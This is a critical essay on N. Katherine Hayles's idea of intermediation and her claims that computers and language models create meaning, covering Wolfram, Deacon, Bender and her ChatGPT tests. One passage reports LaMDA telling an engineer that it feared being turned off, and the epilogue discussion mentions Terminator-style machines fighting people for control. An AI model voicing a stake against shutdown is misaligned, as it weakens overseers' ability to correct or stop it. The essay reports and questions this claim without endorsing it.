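Hayles's central example of intermediation is Wolfram himself. On page 29 she imagines him noticing that the output of a cellular automaton looks strikingly like a mollusc shell. His mind represents the pattern again, as a shell, and he can use it as a building block for something new, such as a theory of how real shells get their markings. He serves as the second mechanism that Gessler had proposed for getting emergence beyond one level.

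Hayles introduces the scene of Wolfram at his screen with the example of DNA and protein folding, in which a digital and an analog process together do what neither could do alone. Digital processes make it easy to correct errors and to break information up and recombine it. Analog processes can carry a pattern from one kind of body to a very different kind, because the two share a form. For the sake of argument, Hayles treats Wolfram's consciousness as analog, so that a shape can pass from his screen to his mind, though she allows that consciousness may actually emerge from analog and digital components working together.

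The comparison fails at its most important step. Physical forces fold a protein, and biologists can study how they do it. In Wolfram's case, the corresponding step is a mind recognizing a shell, and a human brain is vastly more complex than the row of cells it sees. Hayles had objected that automata show only one level of emergence. Her example reaches a second level by relying on a brain, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so it cannot explain how minds arise from anything simpler.

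On page 36 she goes further and says that Wolfram and his automata coevolve "in a strikingly literal sense". When foxes and hares coevolve, both species inherit changes. Wolfram changes too, since what he sees affects what he believes and which rules he tries next. But Rule 110 has the same eight outcomes whoever looks at it, and only Wolfram's choice of which automata to run changes.

The example works much better as an account of collaboration. Wolfram needed a computer to work out the patterns, and the computer could not have noticed that one of them resembled a shell. Hayles finds the same relationship in the military strategists who studied digital networks and then reorganized their units to behave like those networks. In both cases people take a pattern from a machine and build on it, a process we can understand without knowing where minds come from.

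### Brigham's objection

In her review *Do Androids Dream of Electric Mothers?* (2006), Linda Brigham admires the book's open-mindedness but tires of its many strands. She describes intermediation as a weave of organisms, machines, subjects, economies and representations, and says she needs "a little less complexity". She writes that complexity is "too vague and general" to tell us where we are or where we are going. Her criticism is of complexity in general, but it also applies to intermediation, because almost anything that involves people and computers contains feedback loops.

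Brigham also thinks that Hayles chose the wrong scientists. Hayles complains that theorists of emergence have not shown how order arises from the level below, but Brigham lists several who try to, including Hermann Haken and Scott Kelso in physics, Esther Thelen and Linda Smith in the study of child development, and Walter Freeman and Antonio Damasio in neurology. Hayles discusses such work elsewhere, as Brigham acknowledges, but in this book she focuses mostly on cellular automata, which Brigham calls perhaps "the most obnoxious" case.

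Another of Brigham's remarks raises a more specific problem. People who use Microsoft's software form a network, and their use of it strengthens the company, but being part of the network seldom gives them any power over it. Users and the company influence each other, but very unequally. Hayles knows this and writes about "predatory companies like Microsoft" and the commercial pressures on code. But her definition of intermediation doesn't help a reader measure the inequality, and her warning against privileging any one point can make it harder to say who is in control.

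Hayles anticipated some of this, writing on page 38 that her arguments will stand or fall by her detailed studies, not her general claims. That is a reasonable standard, and the chapter on code meets it fairly well. The correction of a stray half volt and Ullman's list of data elements both show exactly what passes between systems. But in both cases the explanation comes from the details, and the word "intermediation" adds little.

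### From media to levels

In 2005, Hayles took the word "intermediation" from Gessler but described his mechanism separately, in her discussion of emergence. In *Intermediation*, Hayles (2007) narrowed the term by making that mechanism its definition. A pattern emerges at one level, and a second medium captures it and represents it with the medium's own basic elements. A new pattern emerges from these elements, and a further medium captures that pattern in turn.

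Artificial-life researchers call the result a dynamical hierarchy. Hayles prefers "dynamic heterarchy" because the higher levels also influence the lower ones. She compares it to a pregnancy, in which the mother's body forms the foetus while the foetus reshapes the mother's body. The comparison appears in the essay's opening pages, which have also been published in Estonian as *Intermediatsioon* (2019).

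Hayles still applied the idea to literature. The abstract of *Intermediation* proposes that feedback loops join "human and digital cognizers", and it takes its examples from the hypertext writer Michael Joyce. In a keynote in July 2007, she listed five components that intermediation requires, according to Rettberg's notes in *Remediating Literature Conference* (2007): different levels of complexity, different media, re-representation, mutual symbiosis and emergent complexity.

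This list partly answers Brigham, because it can rule cases out. Hayles's example in the keynote was *The Jew's Daughter*, an electronic story by Judd Morrissey and Lori Talley. The story appears as a single screen of text with some words in blue. When the reader moves the mouse over a blue word, part of the text changes, and she has to make sense of the page again. The story clearly involves two media, and the reader represents the words on the screen again as a story. But the symbiosis is lopsided, because the program responds to the position of the mouse and not to her interpretation of the story.

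Rettberg also recorded the question "Metaphoric or literal?" from the talk, which Hayles answered with a spectrum of possibilities. *Literature as Human-Machine Intermediation*, a review of her 2008 book, reports that she means the term both literally and metaphorically. She had criticized Wolfram for sliding between computation as a mechanism and as a metaphor, and her own concept has the same ambiguity. She owes an account of how each level produces the next if people and computers literally form a heterarchy. As a metaphor, the heterarchy may help critics read electronic literature, but it doesn't explain emergence.

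By 2019 she had settled on the literal meaning and extended it to all of nature. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) calls every level of organization a medium. Subatomic particles form fairly stable patterns that atoms capture, molecules capture the patterns atoms form, and proteins capture those formed by molecules. She says that the change of medium "locks in" the lower level's patterns, so that emergence can continue on top of them. Each level also contains more information than it passes on. An atom smooths out most of its particles' uncertain behaviour, but an electron can still sometimes appear on the far side of a barrier it lacks the energy to cross.

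The correction of the half volt is a good example of locking in, although Hayles gave it fourteen years earlier and for another purpose. Once the circuit has treated half a volt as 0, the layers above work with an exact digit and are unaffected by the fluctuation. Engineers designed the circuit to do this and can explain how it works. The explanation is much weaker for atoms and molecules. If every level is a medium by definition, a change of medium is just the appearance of a new level and cannot also explain why that level holds together. Physicists explain the stability of atoms and molecules by electrical attraction and the rules of quantum mechanics, and calling an atom a medium adds nothing to that. In 2005 Hayles had complained that Morowitz describes a series of levels without showing how one produces the next, and her own series now has the same weakness.

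Hayles presents the 2019 version as the concept she introduced in 2005. In both, influence runs in more than one direction, but they otherwise differ a good deal. The earlier concept required people, texts or machines, while the later one applies even to a universe without them. In 2005 she rejected "remediation" partly because it gave the cycle a starting point, but the new account has a lowest level and a history that begins with the Big Bang. It is more accurate to say that she kept the name and moved it from interactions between people and machines to Gessler's mechanism for building levels.

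The broader version also lacks an account of how signs arise. The earlier version could take signs for granted, because a world of readers and programmers already contains words, lines of code and people who understand them, but atoms have no signs. Hayles concedes that intermediation "simply assumes" that signs can work through the same dynamics that built up the cosmos, and she turns to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon to explain how signs arise.

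## From intermediation to meaning in language models

Hayles needed an account of signs because by 2019 she wanted to show that computers create meanings. In 2005 she had expected a closely related question, whether machines can think, to fade away. Alan Turing's 1950 paper had started the debate, and sceptics listed things they said no computer could do, such as exercising judgment. Researchers then wrote programs to do them. John Koza's genetic programs, for example, designed electronic filters that had seemed to require a skilled engineer's intuition. Hayles concludes that Turing's question remains philosophically unsettled but is becoming "uninteresting or even irrelevant" (p. 215). She expected the same of the question whether machines have minds. Machines have since done more of the things sceptics ruled out, but people argue about the subject more than they did in 2005, and much of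 Hayles's own later work is about machine minds.

Hayles also returns to Hans Moravec's argument for uploading, which is that consciousness is a pattern of information, so copying the pattern into a computer would re-create the mind. She rejects this because thinking depends on feedback from the body, and a body is very different from a computer. But on page 217 she sees that the Computational Universe could be used to avoid her objection. If computation generates matter, it also generates bodies, and cognition is computational however much it depends on them. This inference is correct but shows very little, because a stone would be computational in the same sense. We therefore can't use it to determine which computers, if any, have minds.

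In the epilogue, Hayles considers how people should treat intelligent machines. She objects to stories like the *Terminator* films, in which a machine refuses to be a passive object and fights people for control, because they assume that subjects have a right to dominate objects. She would rather see machines as "neither objects to dominate nor subjects threatening to dominate me" (page 243), and as embodied things that change her as she deals with them. This attitude is appealing, but adopting it doesn't settle whether a machine threatens anyone, because that depends on what the machine does.

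### Cognition without consciousness

In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles counts as cognition any process that "interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning" (page 22). The definition does not mention consciousness, and her *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* gives experimental reasons for leaving it out. In one experiment, people looked at noisy images containing subtle patterns. They could not describe the patterns, but their response times showed that they had learned to anticipate them. Consciousness also takes about half a second to register a sensation, while the cognition that guides practised movements acts within a fifth of a second.

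The definition also separates cognition from computation. For Hayles, interpreting means selecting from options, so an interpretation can be wrong. Rule 110 computes, but its cells only follow a table, and no context makes one reading of a cell better than another. However, the definition uses the word "meaning", so it cannot show on its own that computers create meaning.

In *Cognitive Modes*, Hayles adds five tests for cognition: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She wants them to exclude thermostats and fixed reflexes. Her example of a response that fails comes from an 1853 experiment in which Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. Each frog still tried to wipe the acid away with a leg, a response Hayles calls inflexible and automatic. But a frog that had lost that leg used the other one, which seems flexible.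 Applying the tests therefore takes a good deal of judgment.

### The argument of 2019

Hayles argues in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* that they can. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Meaning arises when a sign connects something present with something absent, and constraints make such connections possible.
2. Living things evolved constraints and signs.
3. People built both into computers.
4. A system does not have to be autonomous to be cognitive.

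She takes her account of constraints from Terrence Deacon's *Incomplete Nature* (2012). A constraint limits what a system can do, so it points to whatever it excludes, just as a series of odd numbers points to the missing even ones. Most physical systems lose their constraints over time, as when cream spreads through coffee. Some, such as the great storm on Jupiter, produce constraints as long as enough energy flows through them. In a living cell, several such processes maintain one another's constraints, and the whole works towards an end, which is to survive and reproduce.

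Signs arise when natural selection links these processes to changes in the environment. As autumn gets colder, a deciduous tree withdraws sap from its branches and its leaves fall. In the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's terms, the drop in temperature is the sign, the withdrawal of sap is the tree's interpretation, and the coming winter is what the sign stands for. The tree has no idea of winter, and it responds to something absent only because this response helped its ancestors survive.

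Engineers set the constraints in computers. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Hayles describes two "Great Inversions" that follow. First, designers' purposes replace survival and reproduction. Second, computers start with exact symbols and have to work up to flexibility, the reverse of organisms, which had to cope with an uncertain world from the start and reached abstract symbols late.

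She then looks for interpretation inside the machine. Circuits can misread a faded voltage, and cosmic rays can flip a bit, but she sets these errors aside because they have outside causes. In her view, interpretation begins with running programs, which can feed their outputs back in as inputs or take in unpredictable values, such as a reading from the computer's clock. Some programs also guess a subroutine's result, continue, and go back if the guess was wrong.

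The clock reading is a poor example, because a die also has several possible outcomes but interprets nothing. The guess is a better example because it can be wrong. Hayles's robotic system for docking with a satellite is also better. It estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a description of the scene and makes a plan, and it can misjudge the scene and fail to dock. In both cases, though, the designers decided what counts as failure.

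### Deacon and "biologism"

Deacon himself denies that computers are cognitive. He regards them as conduits for programmers' intentions. In his view, computation only passes on constraints that people have imposed, while living cognition generates its own. Hayles calls this "biologism", the mistake of applying to computers the conditions under which living cognition evolved. She agrees that computers are not autonomous, but says they evolve in partnership with people. Together, people and computers form what she calls cognitive assemblages, collectives through which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. Her examples include electrical grids and railway switching systems.

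Deacon also writes that a finished computation has only rearranged matter and energy in the device. Hayles answers that all 7.4 billion people on Earth would have to work full time to do the cognitive work that computers do. This doesn't address his point, because a machine can save an enormous amount of labour without understanding anything, as cranes do.

Her stronger example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with only the rules, played against itself, and after 70 hours could beat the earlier AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Its programmers could not have given it its strategies, because they did not know them. However, they did choose the aim of winning, and nothing good or bad happens to the program when it loses. Wendy Wheeler, whom Hayles criticizes alongside Deacon, says that a sign has value for the organism that experiences it. The dispute is therefore about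 whether meaning requires someone for whom things can go well or badly. Hayles replaces the organism's survival with the designer's purpose, which shows that computers can handle signs on people's behalf but not that the signs mean anything to the computers.

Hayles treats John Searle's Chinese room in a similar way. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book well enough to write convincing replies, and he concluded that a computer understands nothing either. Hayles asks instead what information the computer as a whole contains. She can wake at 5 a.m. without an alarm, so some part of her body must keep time while she sleeps. Similarly, a computer has information about its own clock and code. She calls what a machine can register and respond to its "umwelt", Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a creature can sense it and act in it. This is a useful way to study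 machines, but it replaces Searle's question of whether a computer understands anything with an easier one.

The essay ends by discussing responsibility. One of its cases is a $600 million Amazon contract for US intelligence infrastructure, which includes software that searches emails and social media for patterns. Hayles says such systems act as "ethical agents", but that the people who design, implement and maintain them remain responsible. Her position here is more definite than in her 2005 epilogue because she identifies who must answer for the harm.

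### What language models can mean

Hayles (2022), in *Inside the Mind of an AI*, applied these ideas to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She uses the word "mind" only as an aid to imagination, and states that GPT-3 is not conscious and has no feelings. A child learns the word "cup" while a parent lifts a cup to her mouth, so she associates the word with tastes, movements and the parent's presence. GPT-3 learned only from text, so it connected "tree" with "bark" and "roots" without any experience of a tree. Hayles calls the result a "fragility of reference".

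In one of her examples, GPT-3 denied being conscious, called itself a cold, calculating machine and added that it was replying only "to defend my honor". She takes the last phrase as a slip, though from a human writer it would pass for a good joke. A clearer case comes from *Pharmako-AI*, a book written with GPT-3. When the human author mentioned the trees where they lived, the program produced a passage about seeing foxes, raccoons and deer and feeling happy that the animals accepted it.

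Hayles still thinks that GPT-3 produced meanings of its own kind. She relies on the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who says that meaning is a matter of degree and comes from connections between a word and other things, including other words. A year later, in *Subversion of the Human Aura*, Hayles (2023) described GPT-3 as having a model only of language, not of the world. The two positions are compatible if connections between words are enough for some meaning but not for the full human kind.

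Hayles's book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) places language models in a framework that covers all living things. In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview about the book on The Good Robot podcast, she asks whether a neural network can create meaning and answers "strongly yes". She explains that the network correlates words, builds analogies from the correlations and draws inferences from the analogies. Her example, taken from Stephen Wolfram's examination of the smaller model GPT-2, is that the relation between "king" and "queen" in such a model resembles the relation between "man" and "woman".

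In October 2024 Hayles tested ChatGPT 3.5, by then almost two years old, on Henry James's story *The Figure in the Carpet*. Its narrator, a young critic, fails to find the hidden idea that runs through Hugh Vereker's novels. In one session ChatGPT called the narrator Hugh Vereker and said the novelist had no name. Hayles suggests the model noticed a paradox, since literary critics call the narrator "unnamed", which is itself a kind of name. A simpler explanation is that it mixed up the two characters. In 2005 she had warned against attributing human motives to software, and that warning applies to her explanation.

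Other answers were much better. When Hayles asked what the story reveals about the human sense of self, ChatGPT listed four points, among them that the narrator's self-esteem depends on other people's opinions. She would have given a student an A for this. But ChatGPT could have borrowed from the plentiful criticism of the story online, so she also asked why George Corvick, another critic in the story, manages to find the secret, a question she doubted any critic had discussed. ChatGPT credited his "fresh perspective" and "open mind", but Hayles found little support for this in the text. ChatGPT thus gave one of its weakest answers to the question it was least likely to have borrowed an answer to. This counts against that old model as a reader of James, though not against its successors.

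### Bodies and consciousness

Hayles's view of what the models lack has stayed fairly constant. In *Cognitive Modes* she lists bodies, emotions, desires and preferences. She also says a human-like self needs long-term memory, though chatbots that store notes from earlier conversations now have a form of it. Interviewed by Damiani (2025) in *When We Became Posthuman*, she adds breath, because people understand a poem partly by speaking it, aloud or silently, and a language model has no breathing to coordinate with its words. In Disintegrator's February podcast episode, *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), she goes further, claiming that language models do not speak natural language at all.

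Hayles sees one advantage in this distance. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 649*, she says that language models can now study the human umwelt from outside, as people must study a bat's. But the models learned about people from what people wrote, so much of what they report is still the view from inside.

Hayles has become less certain about machine consciousness. In 2022 she wrote that GPT-3 was clearly not conscious. In *Cognitive Modes* she allows language models a kind of awareness, but one so different from ours that she prefers another word for it. In April 2025 she told Damiani that consciousness comes in degrees, and that if GPT-4.5 was closer to it than earlier systems, conscious machines might not be far off. She also agreed that parts of her newly published *Bacteria to AI* were already obsolete.

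Hayles treats the models' statements about themselves unevenly. Google's LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it had feelings and feared being turned off, and Hayles points out that these may be words from its training texts. But she takes ChatGPT's statements about its limits as a sign that it realizes it is not human, though she allows that its programmers may have prepared such answers. The same doubt applies to both cases, because a model can learn to deny having feelings as well as to claim them.

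### Exact arithmetic and ambiguous prose

Language models are a hard test for Hayles's 2005 account of code, in which every voltage has one exact interpretation and ambiguity comes from people. A model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. In the step called attention, it calculates how relevant the tokens are to one another and combines their information in those proportions. After many such steps it has a score *s* for every possible next token, which it converts into a probability:

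*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

Suppose the text so far is "They met at the" and only two words can come next, "bank" with a score of 2 and "bar" with a score of 1. Their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. The program then draws a random number to choose between them. With the same scores and the same draw, it always chooses the same word.

If a language model outputs the word "bank", the sentence may be about a riverside or a place that keeps money, and the arithmetic can produce the word without resolving the ambiguity. Hayles's 2005 account is therefore right about the circuits. As she had already allowed, their exact operations can produce ambiguous sentences.

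Hayles's view that the ambiguity comes from people needs more revision. Programmers write a spell checker's instructions, but nobody wrote a rule for "bank" in a language model. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted human text well, and earlier words can now shift its vectors for "bank" towards the river meaning or the financial one. The ambiguity began with people, but the network has its own way of representing it and sometimes resolving it.

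Hayles offers a different explanation in The Good Robot. She says ordinary software is overwhelmingly predictable, while neural networks are unpredictable because they are in effect analog systems running on digital computers. But a network's parameters are also stored as digits, even if they seem to vary smoothly. Its outputs are hard to predict partly because of random sampling and partly because of the amount of calculation involved. Rule 110 is also hard to predict, though it has no analog component.

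### What would count as evidence

The linguist Emily Bender denies that language models mean anything. She and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between a linguistic form and something outside language, in particular a speaker's intention. With Timnit Gebru and others, she called the models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words while readers supply the meaning. Even very fluent text isn't enough to count as evidence against her view, because such evidence would have to show an intention, or at least a connection to the world.

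Hayles replies in *Cognitive Modes* that words also get meaning from other words, since otherwise there would be no dictionaries. But a dictionary helps only people who already understand some of the words in it. She also argues that a system which merely predicted the next word could never write a proof or a coherent argument. This confuses the system's task with the method it uses. Predicting the next word of a proof may require something very like following it, so a model can predict the next word and draw inferences too. This weakens the dismissal of models as "mere" prediction, but it does not answer Bender's demand for a connection to the world. Models trained on images or connected to robots partly meet that demand, and Hayles mentions early examples of both.

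Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, described a scene to LaMDA in which a girl named Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion while glancing at Ramesh. Mateo crushes the flower, and Ramesh looks satisfied. LaMDA answered that Lucy might feel slighted, and that Ramesh might be pleased she was learning that Mateo was not always a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas concludes from this answer that the model had learned to represent other minds, and he connects this ability with a theory that consciousness comes from modelling oneself and others. Hayles finds it "almost impossible to believe" that the exchange meant nothing to LaMDA. One good conversation is weak evidence for these claims. Testing a model on many new scenes, with small changes that reverse the right answer, would show whether it keeps track of what people want and know, but success would not show that it feels anything.

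The physicist Sara Walker counts AI as life. She defines life as all objects that only evolution and selection can produce, so the evidence for life is a thing's ancestry rather than its behaviour. Hayles is sympathetic, but by this definition a screwdriver is also life, and calling a machine alive doesn't show whether it means what it writes.

Hayles does not go as far as saying that life and intelligence are computation. In 2019 she agreed "wholeheartedly" with Deacon that brains do not work like computers, and she argues only that both can be cognitive. On this point she is closer to Bender than their dispute suggests. In a February 2026 lecture described by the podcast Voices of VR, Bender criticized AI marketing for relying on the metaphor of the brain as a computer.

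According to Robin Manley, who interviewed Leif Weatherby about *Language Machines* (2025), Weatherby argues that language models have separated language from cognition, much as structuralist theories would suggest. Weatherby criticizes sceptics such as Bender, but his view also undercuts Hayles's. If language can work without cognition, a good paragraph about Henry James may be meaningful and still be no evidence that its producer is cognitive.

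### How far cognition extends

Larsen (2026), reviewing *Bacteria to AI*, describes Hayles's broad view of cognition as panpsychic. The label doesn't quite fit, because panpsychism is the view that mind is present throughout nature. Hayles attributes cognition to all living things and some machines, but she treats the erosion of a rock as a merely physical process. She usually replies to people who want a narrower definition that they treat human cognition as the only kind that counts, and that this belief has helped people justify exploiting other species.

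This is a reason to examine the narrow definition, but evidence for the wide one has to come from cases, some of which are still in dispute. Monica Gagliano's team reported that pea plants could learn to associate a fan with light and grow towards the fan even without the light. Kasey Markel could not reproduce the result, and Gagliano's team replied that he had used different lighting.

Language models are a difficult case even for Hayles's own tests. She changes the first test for them because they sense text rather than their physical surroundings. Learning is also a problem. Some bacteria evolved over several generations to prepare for one sugar when they detected another, but she classed this as adaptation rather than full cognition because the change was genetic. Training a language model is similar in that it shapes the model beforehand, and the parameters usually stay fixed in use.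 Her best evidence that a model learns is therefore that it can pick up a new word or rule in a conversation and apply it a few lines later.
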